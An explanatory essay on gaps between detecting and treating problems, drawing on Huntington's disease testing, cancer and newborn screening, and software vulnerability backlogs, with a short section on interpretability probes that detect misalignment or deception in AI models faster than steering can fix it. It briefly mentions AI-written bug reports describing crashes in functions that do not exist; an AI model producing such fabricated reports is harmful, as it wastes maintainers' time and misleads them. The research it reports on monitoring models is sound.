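# When Detection Outruns Treatment: Precedents from Medicine and Software Security, and What They Mean for AI

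## What does it mean for detection to run ahead of treatment?

Detection runs ahead of treatment when people can find a problem before they can do anything useful about it. Medicine's best-known case is Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disorder. A blood test can show that a healthy twenty-year-old will develop the disease, but doctors have no approved treatment that slows it. They may get one soon. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the US drug regulator aims to decide by 1 May 2027 on an experimental gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain. Software has a case that looks similar. Automated scanners can report flaws in a program faster than the people who maintain it, often unpaid volunteers, can read the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billion installations, describes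 such reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. Each one takes hours to days to assess.

People use "detection without treatment" to describe different problems. One is that no treatment is known. Nobody knows how to stop Huntington's disease, for example. Another is a lack of time. Curl's developers know how to fix most of what the scanners find, and Stenberg adds that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw, but they don't have enough hours to do the work. People also stretch the phrase to cover cases where a treatment is available but giving it would be a mistake.

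### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes no remedy exists. This is still true of Huntington's disease, and it was true of HIV and Alzheimer's disease during the years when doctors had a test but no effective drug. Only research into treatment can close this kind of gap. Until it does, the test can be useful only in other ways, such as by letting people change their plans.

More often, a remedy exists but is in short supply or arrives too late. Most of the bugs that software teams leave unfixed are of this kind. A competent programmer could fix almost any one of them, but no team can fix them all. Hospitals have the same problem. *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), from the World Health Organization's European office, calls it unethical to promote screening where people would struggle to get effective treatment. It also advises against a screening programme in any health system so stretched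 that patients who already have symptoms go without good care. More money and staff help with this kind of gap, but not with Huntington's, at least not quickly.

Detection can make things worse when the treatment does more harm than the condition. A surgeon can remove a slow-growing prostate tumour that would never have troubled the patient, and the operation can leave him impotent or incontinent. The main examples come from screening for prostate, thyroid and breast cancer. In these cases it helps to treat less, and doctors have partly learned to do so by monitoring some cancers instead of operating on them.

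Sometimes the finding is wrong, and there is nothing to treat. Stenberg's slides include an AI-written report of a crash in a function that does not exist. False alarms in cancer screening are another example. In both cases, a better test or a second look helps.

Real cases mix the two problems, a shortage of treatment and findings that don't need treatment. Invented bug reports take up hours that maintainers need for real ones, so a run of wrong findings can create a shortage where there had been enough capacity for repair. It still matters which problem dominates a particular backlog, because hiring more surgeons helps when treatment is scarce but harms patients when the findings don't need treatment.

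### Screening, diagnosis and prediction

*Screening* means testing people who have no symptoms in order to find disease early. The UK government's guidance, *NHS screening explained*, compares it to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who remain are more likely to have the condition and are offered further investigation. *Diagnosis* establishes whether a person has the disease, either after a positive screening result or when a patient comes to the doctor with symptoms.

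A *predictive test* tells a healthy person whether they will, or probably will, develop a disease later. The test for Huntington's disease counts the repeats of a short stretch of DNA, known as CAG, in the Huntington's gene. As UC Davis Health's *Genetics* explains, the same test is diagnostic when a doctor suspects the disease and predictive when the person has no symptoms. A high count means that symptoms will come at some point in life. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme treats Huntington's as the exception, since other gene variants in predictive testing raise the chance of disease without making it inevitable. Those less certain results are often easier to act on, because someone at raised risk may be able to have closer monitoring or change how they live.

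### Why most alarms can be false

Two numbers describe how well a test performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. A healthy person the test flags is a *false positive*, and an ill person it clears is a *false negative*.

A person with a positive result will want to know how likely they are to be ill. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give this probability. It is called the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose 10 people in a population of 10,000 are ill. The test catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%.

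| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Test negative | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The test raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones. A person with a positive result has a chance of just under 2% of being ill. The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the disease, is

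$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Raising sensitivity alone to 100% adds one true alarm and leaves the chance that a positive result is correct at about 2%. Better specificity helps more. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* works through an equally rare disease with a test that never misses a case and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people, which raises the chance to about 9%. Testing a group in which the disease is more common helps most. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill, the original test would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two in three positives would be correct. This is why the same test can be useful for patients with a suggestive rash and a fever but nearly useless for screening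 the general population.

None of this is unique to medicine. In 2017, Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff, looking for people on a watch list. Scientific American reports that the system flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them. Those errors affected roughly 1.4% of the crowd, which sounds tolerable, but they made up 93% of the alarms.

The usual solution is a second test. Repeating the same test on the 509 people with positive results would leave about 8 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about one positive in four would be correct. This calculation assumes that the two runs make errors independently. They often don't, because whatever harmless oddity caused the first false alarm may well cause another, so a follow-up test that works in a different way is safer. Either way, somebody has to examine 509 people to find 8 or 9 true cases, and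 that work begins to reduce the capacity for treatment.

### When the alarm is correct and still does harm

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. Just and Lenza (2025), in *Overdiagnosis*, distinguish it from a false positive, where the person turns out not to have cancer. An overdiagnosed cancer is real but would have caused no trouble in that person's lifetime. It can be harmless because it grows very slowly or not at all, or because the patient dies of something else first.

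In the table above, overdiagnosed people would be among the nine true alarms, so they count as successes. A test with perfect specificity would still detect them. Sharper instruments may detect more of them, because high-resolution scans pick up smaller tumours, which are often the least aggressive.

Follow-up eventually exposes most false positives, but in a case of overdiagnosis it confirms the cancer. The patient is treated and survives, and everyone involved has reason to think the treatment worked. According to WHO's guide, doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they must offer treatment to all of them. Overdiagnosis therefore shows up in population statistics. South Korean hospitals began offering cheap thyroid scans in 1999, and within a decade recorded cases had risen dramatically. Just and Lenza point out that deaths did not rise in proportion, and that no great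 improvement in treatment over those years could explain the difference. The scans were most likely finding cancers that did not need to be found.

### From a software flaw to a fix

A bug is any error in a program. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, and plenty of bugs are not vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of such flaws since 1988, divides the path to a repair into six phases:

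1. A researcher discovers the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to whoever makes the software, or to a coordinator who passes it on.
3. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others waiting. This sorting by validity and urgency is *triage*.
4. Developers write and test a remedy, ideally a *patch*, which is a change to the software that removes the flaw.
5. The public learns of the flaw and of the remedy.
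6. The people who run the software install the patch.

A patch protects only the users who install it, so users can remain exposed to a flaw after developers have fixed it. The queue can form at any of these phases, and triage alone can take a great deal of work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked private reports for six open-source projects.

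Once a software flaw is public, it normally receives an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, an entry contains an identifying number such as CVE-1999-0067, a brief description, and references to reports and advisories. The number lets people in different organisations know that they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not fix the flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the bodies that assign the numbers do not help with patching. In mid-November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year. That total does not show how many of the flaws have patches, how many users have installed them, or how many of the flaws an attacker would ever try to exploit.

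An attacker needs an *exploit*, a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability. Building one takes further work after learning that the flaw exists, and defenders have long relied on that delay, which may be shrinking. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves less time to patch. Unlike a tumour, which grows no faster because a radiologist has described it, a software flaw can become more dangerous once people know about it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that such knowledge can favour attackers when those who run the software have no way to remedy the problem.

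### Why the question arises for AI

Developers of AI models may soon face a similar gap, or may face one already. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and some hope it will reveal *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims or showing behaviour that its developers did not intend. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. *Steering* means altering that activity while the model runs to change its output. Researchers seem to be much better at reading a model's internals than at changing them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes targeted repairs to a model's internals as promising but "not yet fully practical", while retraining is expensive and risks unexpected side effects. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel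 and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 400 short medical cases. Given one dangerous case and one harmless case at random, a probe on a small language model would rank the dangerous one higher about 98% of the time, yet the model's written answers missed 79 of the 144 dangerous cases. The best steering method tested corrected 19 of those 79 answers but made 4 of the 65 correct ones wrong. The study looked at medical mistakes rather than misalignment, tested two small models on a single task, and did not try retraining. Its scoring also exaggerated the misses, since a refined method of reading the answers raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain even in this one setting, but scoring errors are a less likely explanation for the low rate of repair, because the same scoring applied before and after steering.

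## When is a test worth running if nothing can be cured?

A test can be worth running without a cure because people can use the result in other ways, such as taking a faulty product off the market, deciding against having a child or writing a will. A test is worthless if no result would change what anyone does. Decision theorists have a formula for a test's value that is simple enough to work through by hand. Deciding what to include in it is harder, and doctors and health officials have argued about that since at least the 1950s.

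### The value of information

The *value of information* is how much better the expected outcome is when one can see a test result before acting. (An expected outcome is an average weighted by probability.) To calculate it, find the best action after each possible result and average the outcomes of those actions over the results. Then subtract the expected outcome of the best single action one could choose without the test:

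$$\text{value} = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\max_{a} E[U(a)\mid r]\;-\;\max_{a} E[U(a)]$$

Here *r* is a test result, *P(r)* is its probability, *a* is an action, and *U(a)* measures how good the action's outcome is. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces a version of this idea to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

If the same action is best whatever a test shows, the test's value is zero, because people would do equally well on average without it. Allenbrand (2026) proves this in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, and also proves that the value cannot be negative before subtracting the test's drawbacks. Those drawbacks include expense, delay and any harm to the patient. After subtracting them, a test that changes nothing has negative value, and greater accuracy does not help unless it changes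 what people do.

The proof that information cannot hurt assumes that people choose the best action after every result. Sometimes the best action is to ignore an alarming result, but a frightened patient or a doctor who fears a lawsuit may not be able to do that.

### A worked example

Suppose a product, such as a batch of medicine or a piece of software, has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The flaw costs 100 if nobody acts. Withdrawing the product costs 20 whether or not it is flawed. A remedy, where one exists, costs 12 and always works. Without a test, the cheapest choice is to leave the product alone, at an expected cost of 10. A perfect test changes the costs as follows.

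| What people can do about a flaw | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Withdraw the product | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Withdraw it or apply the remedy | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |

If withdrawal is the only option, people lose 20 in the one case in ten where the perfect test finds a flaw. That averages 2, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 8. A remedy would add only 0.8, because withdrawal is nearly as good in this example. If withdrawal meant losing 90, the test would be worth only 1 without the remedy and still 8.8 with it. The value of detection without a cure therefore depends on how good the next-best action is. A company can take a product off the market at a loss, but a patient with a failing brain has no comparable option.

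Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test misses 10% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound products, and withdrawal is the only option. The test flags 18% of products, and half of those are flawed. Leaving a flagged product alone would cost 50 on average, so it makes sense to withdraw it at a cost of 20. Averaged over all products, withdrawals cost 3.6 and missed flaws, which occur in 1% of products, cost 1. The total is 4.6, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 5.4.

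Böttcher and Felder's version of the formula shows where the 5.4 comes from. It applies when people would leave the product alone without a test:

$$\text{value} = p \times \text{sensitivity} \times b \;-\; (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})\times l$$

Here *p* is the probability of a flaw. Withdrawing a flawed product saves *b* = 80, and withdrawing a sound one wastes *l* = 20. On average, correct alarms save 0.1 × 0.9 × 80 = 7.2, and false alarms waste 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8.

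Now suppose the flaw is rarer, with a probability of 1%. The same test raises alarms 10.8% of the time, but only one alarm in twelve is correct. Leaving a flagged product alone costs about 8.3 on average, while withdrawing it costs 20. A positive result therefore no longer justifies withdrawal, and the test is worth 0. It would still be worth 0 if the remedy were available, because the remedy costs 12. The test would do harm if people withdrew every flagged product anyway, since their expected cost would rise from 1 to about 2.3.

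This test is useful only when the chance of a flaw is between about 2.7% and 69%. Below that range people should ignore an alarm, and above it they should withdraw the product even after a negative result. If the test costs 1, the range shrinks to between about 4% and 65%. A remedy lowers the bottom of the range, to about 1.5% if the test is free, because a cheaper response is worth making on weaker evidence. Allenbrand finds the same pattern in repeated blood tests for a suspected heart attack, which are most useful for patients at intermediate risk because one more result is unlikely to change what the doctor does for the others.

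### Wilson and Jungner's ten principles

People with no symptoms usually have a low chance of any particular disease, so screening tends to sit near the lower end of that range. In 1968 the World Health Organization published the list of principles that screening committees still start from. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, set out ten conditions:

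1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. An accepted treatment exists for patients with recognised disease.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a latent or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops, including the path from latent to declared illness.
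8. Doctors have agreed whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole.
10. The search for cases continues over time and is not a one-off campaign.

Wilson and Jungner called the ability to treat "perhaps the most important" of their criteria for screening. They based this on the old medical rule against doing harm. Telling people about a condition does them no good, and may harm them, when earlier treatment has not been shown to help. Their example was lung cancer. Chest X-rays could find tumours before patients had symptoms, but in at least one survey those patients had little if any better prospects than patients who came in with symptoms. Wilson and Jungner doubted that mass screening for lung cancer would serve any purpose, and preferred to warn people about smoking.

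Wilson and Jungner also saw that early detection can prevent anyone from learning whether it works. Once doctors routinely treat a latent condition, they consider it unethical to leave a comparison group untreated, so nobody can run the trial. Wilson and Jungner thought this could soon happen with mildly raised blood pressure, and they worried about diabetes too. In one survey of people over 21, about 16% counted as diabetic by the blood-sugar threshold then in common use. That implied a rate of about 13% for England and Wales as a whole, and nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases did any good. They advised against alerting people with borderline results until trials had shown whether treatment helped.

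The requirement for a treatment was not new in 1968. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) compares Wilson and Jungner's ten principles with earlier lists and finds it in all of them. The lists differ more on whether screening can start where facilities for care are lacking. Ten criteria from a 1951 American conference, which Levin published in 1955, allowed this if the community might be willing to meet the needs that screening uncovered. Wilson and Jungner wanted the facilities in place beforehand. Levin's version is a reasonable bet if a count of untreated patients will persuade somebody to pay for clinics, but it is cruel to those patients if nobody will.

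### How committees weigh benefit against harm today

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the health service in all four UK nations, using 20 criteria that it last updated in 2022. Under its *Criteria for a population screening programme*, the committee now wants both an effective treatment and evidence that treating people before they have symptoms gives them better outcomes than usual care does. It also expects randomised trials to show that the whole programme reduces illness or death. Its *Evidence review criteria* relax this last expectation slightly for programmes aimed at high-risk groups, where such trials may be impractical or unethical.

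The committee requires the benefits of screening to outweigh the harms, which include overdiagnosis, false positives, false reassurance and uncertain findings. It also considers what else the health service could do with the money. Benefits to relatives count where there is evidence for them, but they cannot justify a programme on their own. If the person screened has no prospect of benefit, the committee stops considering the proposal.

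The US equivalent is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations determine which preventive services patients receive free of charge. For each service, its members estimate the net benefit, meaning the benefit minus the harms, and judge how certain they are of that estimate. They then use a grid to turn these two judgements into a grade.

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
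|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force advises doctors to offer services graded A or B, to offer a C service only to selected patients, and to discourage a D service. An I means that the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefit against harm. The Task Force gives most weight to outcomes that patients can feel or care about, such as pain or death, and less to laboratory measurements. It counts psychological and social harms as well as physical ones, and it accepts weaker evidence for harms than for benefits because the people who would receive these services feel well. Unlike the UK committee, it does not weigh financial cost.

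How the Task Force will apply these rules is uncertain. It normally meets three times a year, but Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reports that it had not met for a year when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed eight members to the 16-seat panel in September 2026.

### Which genetic findings should a laboratory report?

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genome to explain one illness often already has the data to check for many others, at little extra cost. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics publishes a list of genes whose harmful variants laboratories should report even when they are unrelated to the reason for the test. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) brings this minimum list to 84 genes. The list is meant to identify risks that established treatment or prevention can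 greatly reduce. A finding has to be what the college calls *actionable*, meaning that it changes what someone can usefully do. The list includes BRCA1, whose harmful variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but not the gene for Huntington's disease.

The working group makes a fine distinction for a gene called ABCD1. Harmful variants of the gene cause adrenoleukodystrophy, which destroys the brain in some boys. Doctors can treat the brain disease with a transplant or gene therapy, but only if they start early. The gene is on the X chromosome, so a boy has one copy and a girl usually has two. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a harmful variant in a boy, but recommend against reporting a single harmful copy in a girl or woman. She is less likely to develop a treatable form of the disease and more likely to develop a disorder that causes stiff limbs and loss of bladder control,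 and no current treatment changes the course of that disorder. The variant could matter a great deal to her if she wanted children, but the group aims to leave out findings that are mostly untreatable or that only inform decisions about reproduction.

Lee and colleagues are also wary of overdiagnosis. Estimates of how common adrenoleukodystrophy is rose from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 4,000 after states began screening newborns for it. The group leaves open whether doctors had been missing many cases or some of the newly identified children will never fall ill.

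A serious risk is also not enough to put a gene on the list. In one study of affected families, 62% of those with harmful variants of the gene RUNX1 had cases of blood cancer. The group still left RUNX1 out. The figure came from families already known to doctors because of their symptoms, and there was little evidence that regular blood counts or bone marrow samples would help anyone. Eligibility for a clinical trial does not count as a treatment under the group's rules either.

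### Does knowing count as a benefit?

A woman with a harmful ABCD1 variant might well want the information that the college advises laboratories not to report. Health researchers distinguish *clinical utility*, an improvement in health because a result changed someone's care, from *personal utility*, anything else a person gains by knowing, such as a chance to plan or an end to uncertainty. The dispute is about whether officials should count personal utility when they decide which tests to offer.

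The formula doesn't restrict actions to medical ones, so a couple's decision against another pregnancy counts as a change of action, just as a surgeon's decision to cancel an operation does. Relief and dread can also be included, as benefits or harms of the test itself. Blumberg, whose list Schielen compares with others, argued in 1957 that a true negative result could be valuable to someone debilitated by worry about a disease.

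Official bodies already accept part of this argument. The UK committee does not require proof that screening reduces illness when its only purpose is to let people make an informed choice, as with testing for Down's syndrome or for carriers of cystic fibrosis. Instead, trials must show that the test measures risk accurately, and the information must be valuable and easy to understand for the person who receives it. The Task Force also treats some uses of knowledge as outcomes. *Procedure Manual Section 6* explains that the Task Force found the evidence for screening older people for cognitive impairment inadequate partly because there were no data on decision-making by patients and families, which suggests it would have considered such data.

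The main objection to justifying screening by personal utility is that the people invited did not ask for the test. Someone who requests a test at a clinic has shown that they want the result, but a screening programme invites millions of people who have not, and some of them would rather not know. Wilson and Jungner thought that borderline patients, if told their results at all, should be told they were not diseased. Personal utility is also hard to disprove. A trial can show that a programme failed to save lives, but almost any result will interest somebody, so if interest were enough, no test would ever fail. Finally, a health service that spends money on peace of mind for one group may have less to spend on treating another.

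Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate allowing a test from providing it to everyone. Personal utility seems a good reason to let an adult have a test they understand and want. It is a much weaker reason for a government to test everybody, and it is weakest when the person tested cannot choose, as with babies, whose parents can choose and would gain most from knowing.

### Newborn screening for Krabbe disease

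New York began screening every newborn for Krabbe disease, an inherited shortage of an enzyme called GALC, in 2006. Babies with the infantile form become irritable and stiff, lose mental abilities and usually die before the age of two. Other forms begin later in childhood or in adulthood, and the adult form varies widely. The only potential treatment is a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor. The case for testing at birth, according to *Consensus guidelines for newborn screening, diagnosis and treatment*, is that a transplant before symptoms appear improves survival, but most babies without a family history of the disease are diagnosed after symptoms begin, when they are no longer eligible.

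*Newborn screening for Krabbe disease in New York State* (Orsini, Kay and colleagues, 2016) describes how the programme worked. Technicians measured an enzyme's activity in a dried spot of each baby's blood. If it was 12% of that day's average or less, the laboratory looked for mutations in the enzyme's gene. Babies with at least one mutation went to specialists, who ran neurological tests on those at high risk to decide whether they needed an urgent transplant.

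*Clinical outcomes of children with abnormal newborn screening results for Krabbe disease* (Wasserstein et al., 2016) reports on almost two million infants, five of whom had the early infantile form. One died of the disease untreated, and two died of transplant complications. The two survivors, who both had transplants, have moderate to severe developmental delays.

The disease was also rarer than expected. The Wadsworth Center, the state health department's laboratory, puts the rate in New York at about 1 in 300,000 births, compared with the usual estimate of about 1 in 100,000. Among two million babies, the usual rate would mean 20 cases and the New York rate six or seven. Meanwhile, the programme was finding many children whose future nobody could predict. Wasserstein and colleagues counted 46 who had no symptoms at the time, about nine for every baby with the early form. The medical news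 site MDedge reports 14 infants at high risk, 37 at moderate risk and 92 at low risk. These families received a warning they had not asked for, and they could not know when the illness would come or whether it would come at all.

The clinical utility of Krabbe screening is hard to judge. Screening does change what doctors do, and two of the five babies are alive, when all five would probably have died very young without a transplant. Whether that outweighs the deaths from treatment and the worry in dozens of other families depends on how one values a life with severe disability, and five cases are too few to estimate the benefit with any confidence. Wasserstein and colleagues concluded that New York's experience raised questions about the screening's risks, benefits and practicality. Supporters reply that delays in treatment harmed the first five babies, and that babies treated more recently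 have done better. They add that screening is now much more precise because laboratories can measure psychosine, a substance that builds up in the disease.

Advocates of personal utility also argue that an early answer spares a family the "diagnostic odyssey", the long series of tests and referrals that some people go through before anyone can name their illness. PHE Screening's *Listening to what people think of the UK National Screening Committee* (2015) reports that the committee slightly changed the wording of its criteria to reflect this argument, although the committee has kept its rule that the person screened must stand to benefit.

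Sparing families a long search for a diagnosis is a weaker reason to test for Krabbe disease than it first appears. The infantile form progresses so fast that the search is short, and the family mainly loses the chance of a transplant, which is a medical loss. A long search is more likely in the later forms, but in those a newborn's result cannot show whether or when the child will fall ill. Parents of such a child may avoid a search that would have begun with symptoms, but face years of check-ups on a child who seems well. An early answer helps the family more if the parents plan another baby, because doctors can test that child at birth and transplant in time, though this benefit also depends on treatment.

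In 2024 the US health secretary added Krabbe disease to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel, the list of conditions the federal government advises states to screen newborns for. The listing covers only the infantile form, which doctors can treat if they act within weeks.

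## What did people do when they could learn they would get Huntington's disease?

Most people at risk chose not to find out. In Britain, fewer than one in five adults with an affected parent took the predictive test in its first two decades. Unlike newborns screened for Krabbe disease, adults at risk of Huntington's can decide for themselves, so their choices are some of the best evidence on how much people want a diagnosis that doctors can't act on. Those who took the test mostly coped better than doctors had feared, although they had volunteered for it and had counselling first.

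### The disease and the repeat count

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, causing involuntary movements, loss of mental abilities and psychiatric symptoms such as depression. NHS Genomics Education's *Presentation* gives an average age of onset of 40 and a life expectancy of 15 to 20 years from diagnosis, so many people have children before they know they are ill. An affected parent usually has one faulty copy of the gene and one normal copy, and passes one on at random. One faulty copy is enough to cause the disease, so each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

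The gene holds the instructions for a protein called huntingtin, and too many CAG repeats produce a harmful form of it. The laboratory bases the test result on whichever of a person's two copies of the gene has more repeats. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of 1,828 British tests from 2010 to 2014 on people at 50% risk.

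| CAG repeats | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 27 or fewer | The person will not develop the disease | 857 (46.9%) |
| 28–35 | The person should stay well, but the repeats may lengthen in a child | 77 (4.2%) |
| 36–39 | The person may or may not develop the disease | 82 (4.5%) |
| 40 or more | The person will develop the disease, given a long enough life | 812 (44.4%) |

The test is therefore a little less certain than its reputation suggests. About one person in 22 learned only that they might fall ill. Even a repeat count above 40 doesn't predict when symptoms will start. Higher counts tend to bring earlier symptoms, but the link is too weak for a doctor to tell a healthy 25-year-old whether they have ten more years without symptoms or thirty.

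### From a family marker to a direct test

In 1983 James Gusella, Nancy Wexler and colleagues found a genetic marker for Huntington's disease, ten years before anyone identified the gene. A marker is a stretch of DNA that varies between people and is easy to recognise. Because this one lies close to the gene, parents usually pass the two on together. Doctors could work out which version of the marker accompanied the disease in a family and check whether a healthy relative had inherited it.

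Clinics began offering this test, known as linkage testing, in 1986. They needed blood from several relatives, often including someone already ill. The result was only a probability, because a marker and a gene occasionally separate when chromosomes exchange pieces. Some families got no result because their markers did not distinguish the faulty copy of the gene from the normal one.

After an international group found the gene in 1993, laboratories could count its repeats in one person's blood sample without involving the family, and linkage testing almost disappeared. Of the 9,407 British tests that Baig and colleagues analysed, 27 used linkage alone, and nearly all the linkage tests took place before 1994.

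### Most people who could take the test did not

In surveys during the 1980s, more than half of the people at risk typically said they would take a predictive test, and in some surveys about three-quarters did. Karen Anderson, a psychiatrist who runs a Huntington's clinic in Washington, recalls in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) that in 1993 she and others expected many people to want the test simply to end the uncertainty. She says that 10% to 15% of those who know they are at risk have taken it, and that this share has hardly changed over time. It is easier to say yes to a hypothetical test, when one can imagine a good result, than to go to an appointment for a real one with an even chance of a bad result.

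The best count comes from Britain, where all 23 testing centres sent anonymised forms to a central database. Baig and colleagues analysed the tests from 1993 to 2014. The median age of the people tested was 37, and 56% of those whose sex was recorded were women. Of the 9,407 tests, 8,441 were on people at 50% risk. Of these, 4,629 (54.8%) were negative and 3,790 (44.9%) were positive, with 22 results missing or unreadable. Fewer than half were positive because the 50% risk applies at birth. The risk is a little lower for someone who has reached 45 without symptoms, since some people with the mutation would have become ill by then.

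Counting the people who took the test is easier than counting those who could have. Britain has no complete register of families with the disease, so Baig and colleagues estimated the number at risk with a formula from an Australian group:

$$\text{uptake} = \frac{\text{tests on adults at 50\% risk}}{\text{adults at 50\% risk at the start} + \text{those who joined them later}}$$

The researchers assumed that 12.3 in every 100,000 adults have the disease and that, for each of those adults, 4.2 people are at 50% risk. After filling gaps in the records, they estimated that there were about 8,400 tests from 1994 to 2014 and that uptake was 17.4%, which implies roughly 48,000 people at risk. Their margin of 16.9% to 18.0% covers only chance variation. The larger uncertainty is how common the disease is, since two British databases of family doctors' records gave very different figures. Uptake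 ranged from 13.7% to 26.8% under the other assumptions they tried, so most people at risk had not taken the test under any of them.

Studies using the same formula found 15.4% in the Australian state of Victoria and about 14.5% in Northern Ireland. Slovenia reported 44.7%, but researchers there compared the number of tests only with the number of people doctors already knew to be at risk. Demand in Britain also fell. From 1994 to 1998, centres performed an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk, and 362 a year after that. The early peak probably included people who had been waiting years for a direct test.

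Not everyone in the untested majority had refused testing. Some did not know that a relative had the disease, and others may have been unable to travel to a clinic or take time off work. The PHAROS study, which ran from 1999 to 2008, is more informative about refusal because it recruited 1,001 people at risk who had chosen not to learn their status. Anderson and her colleagues analysed the answers of 733 of them. The two main reasons they gave for not being tested were that no effective treatment or cure existed and that they could not unlearn the result.

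A good drug would remove the first reason but not the second. The proof that information cannot hurt depends on people being able to ignore a result when that is best, and the people in PHAROS doubted that they could ignore this one. Many expected a treatment within ten years that would ease or postpone symptoms, so waiting may have seemed sensible to them. They were too optimistic about postponing symptoms.

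### What the results did to people

Doctors had feared that bad results would lead to suicides, but the first substantial evidence was reassuring. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year. Linkage testing had raised the estimated risk for 37 people and lowered it for 58. The estimate was unchanged for the other 40, who had either declined the test or received no answer from it.

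People with good news became less distressed. Those with bad news were no worse on any measure than before the test, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. After twelve months, both groups were less depressed and had a greater sense of well-being than the 40 people whose risk had not changed. Uncertainty may be harder to live with than bad news, but people were not assigned to the three groups at random. Some of the 40 had backed out of testing, perhaps because they were already struggling, and others were disappointed not to get an answer.

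A study of 135 people is too small to show how often rare harms occur, so Almqvist and colleagues (1999) asked testing centres around the world about suicides, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions after a test. Among 4,527 people tested, the centres knew of 5 suicides, 21 attempts and 18 admissions, so just under 1% had one of these events. All five people who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, as did about half of those who attempted it. A recent psychiatric history and unemployment were associated with higher risk.

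These figures rule out the wave of suicides that some doctors had expected, but they can't show how many events the test caused. Huntington's disease itself raises the risk of suicide, and the survey had no comparison group of untested people at similar risk. Centres could also report only the events they had heard about, and they may never have learned what happened to people who stopped coming.

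Broadstock, Michie and Marteau (2000) reviewed 15 papers on predictive genetic testing, most of them about Huntington's. None reported a rise in distress among carriers or non-carriers in the year after testing. How people felt before the test predicted their later distress better than the result did. But Timman and colleagues (2004), who followed Dutch participants for seven to ten years, argued that earlier studies had underestimated the harm, because people who dropped out had been more distressed than those who stayed. Carriers also became more pessimistic again as they neared the age at which symptoms usually begin, a change that a one-year study of 30-year-olds would miss.

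Huggins and colleagues (1992), working in the Canadian programme, described people who struggled even after learning that they were at low risk. Some felt guilty towards affected brothers and sisters. Others had planned their lives around an early death and now had to live with those decisions.

All of these studies observed people who had asked for the test, and most people at risk had not asked. Those who expected to cope badly presumably didn't ask, and they may have been right about themselves. The results are good evidence that a prepared volunteer can usually cope with very bad news, but poor evidence about what would happen if a health service tested everyone at risk, or if a laboratory reported the result to someone who had come in about something else.

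### The protocol that clinics built around the test

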